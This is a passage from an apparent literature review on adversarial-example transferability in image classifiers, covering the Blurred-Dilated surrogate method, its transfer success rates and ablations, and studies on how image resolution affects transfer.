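Deng, Wu and colleagues, in *Blurred-Dilated Method for Adversarial Attacks* (2023), improved transfer by making the surrogate keep more fine detail, which looks like the opposite approach. They argue that networks discard detail each time they shrink their feature maps, and that different networks discard different details. Perturbations from a surrogate that keeps more detail should therefore damage features many networks use.

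An ordinary ResNet-50 halves the resolution five times, reducing a 224×224 input to 7×7 feature maps. The modified version halves it only three times, leaving 28×28 maps. Before each of these halvings, a BlurPool layer applies Gaussian smoothing to the maps. In the later layers, dilated convolutions spread the nine inputs of a 3×3 filter over a 5×5 area to compensate for the larger maps. Deng and colleagues then fine-tune the network on ImageNet to recover its accuracy.

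The table gives average success rates for momentum attacks on unseen models. The ResNet-20 row is for CIFAR-10, and the others are for ImageNet.

| Surrogate | 4/255, ordinary | 4/255, modified | 16/255, ordinary | 16/255, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.7 | 56.8 | 68.9 | 95.3 |
| VGG-16 | 31.9 | 42.4 | 72.8 | 86.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 33.0 | 44.8 | 76.2 | 88.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9 | 34.3 | 61.2 | 82.3 |
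| ResNet-20 | 48.1 | 53.6 | 95.2 | 97.2 |

The modification helped every surrogate, and ResNet-50 by far the most. It helped least on CIFAR-10, where the networks already do less downsampling, which fits the explanation. There was also little room for improvement on CIFAR-10 at 16/255.

However, an ablation on ResNet-50 casts some doubt on the explanation. Average success at 16/255 was 85.4% without the dilated convolutions and 69.9% without BlurPool, barely above the 68.9% of the unmodified network. If the version without BlurPool kept the larger feature maps, as it appears to, then preserving detail achieved almost nothing by itself and the blur produced most of the improvement. The exact contributions are uncertain because the full method scores 91.0% in this comparison and 95.3% in the main results, with no explanation for the difference.

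Fine-tuning may also be a confounder. Deng and colleagues did not fine-tune the ordinary networks in the same way, and further training can change transfer even when the architecture stays the same.

The two methods don't contradict each other. Scale-space prompts change the size of the training images, while the Blurred-Dilated method keeps the input at 224×224 and changes how much the network shrinks its feature maps. Lowering the input resolution doesn't reduce this shrinking, because an ordinary ResNet-50 halves the maps' width and height five times whatever the image size.

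The explanations are harder to reconcile. Naseer and colleagues suggest that training with less detail improves transfer, while Deng and colleagues suggest that the surrogate should keep more detail. Both could be partly right if smoothing helps, since shrinking an image and BlurPool both suppress the finest patterns. This is speculation, however, and Jiang and Chen found that smoothing harmed attacks from robust surrogates.

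Deng and colleagues also observe that adversarial examples usually transfer better between CIFAR models than between ImageNet models, and attribute this to CIFAR's smaller images, which need less downsampling. But the CIFAR targets also take 32×32 images, the datasets have 10 or 100 classes instead of 1,000, and the networks differ, so the observation doesn't show that a low-resolution surrogate would work well against a target that takes 224×224 images.

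### Surrogates trained at different resolutions

A direct test would be to train one architecture from scratch at several resolutions and attack the same targets with each model. The closest studies vary something else.

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) is probably the closest study, though it varies the scale of the attack rather than the resolution at which the surrogate was trained. Segmentation models label every pixel of an image. One of the models tested, DeepLab v2, can process an image at several scales. Attacks computed on images at 50% of full resolution transferred poorly to DeepLab v2 at other scales and to other architectures. Attacks computed at full resolution, or at several scales together, transferred best. The other models had all been trained at full resolution, so the 50% attacks may have transferred poorly because of the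 mismatch. These results are evidence against attacking at low resolution alone, but they are compatible with some benefit from combining scales.

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) defines "cross-resolution transferability" for object detectors that accept images of different sizes as whether a perturbation made at one size still works after resizing to another. This depends on the perturbation and the detector's tolerance for resizing, and again the training resolution does not vary.

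*Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a surrogate trained so that adversarial examples made on it fool a set of existing models. Training it directly at 224×224 was slow and unstable. To help it converge, the first stage used images shrunk by a factor of four, the second by a factor of two, and the third full-size images, with new layers added at each stage. Without a comparable surrogate trained at full size throughout, it is unclear whether the small images affected transfer.

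Su and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet networks with several input sizes, but the sizes varied along with the architectures, which had a large effect of their own. With an iterative attack, transfer between ResNets of different depths was close to 100%, as it was within the DenseNet and VGG families, but transfer to other families could be much worse. Differences that large would make any effect of input size hard to find.

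The models for a direct test would not be hard to produce, since the *DeiT III* experiment already used suitable ones. An experimenter could attack such models at 224×224 and compare how well the attacks transfer to a fixed set of targets. Using 224×224 throughout would avoid resizing the perturbations. The models trained at 224×224 would need the same final fine-tuning as the others, and each training resolution would need several runs.
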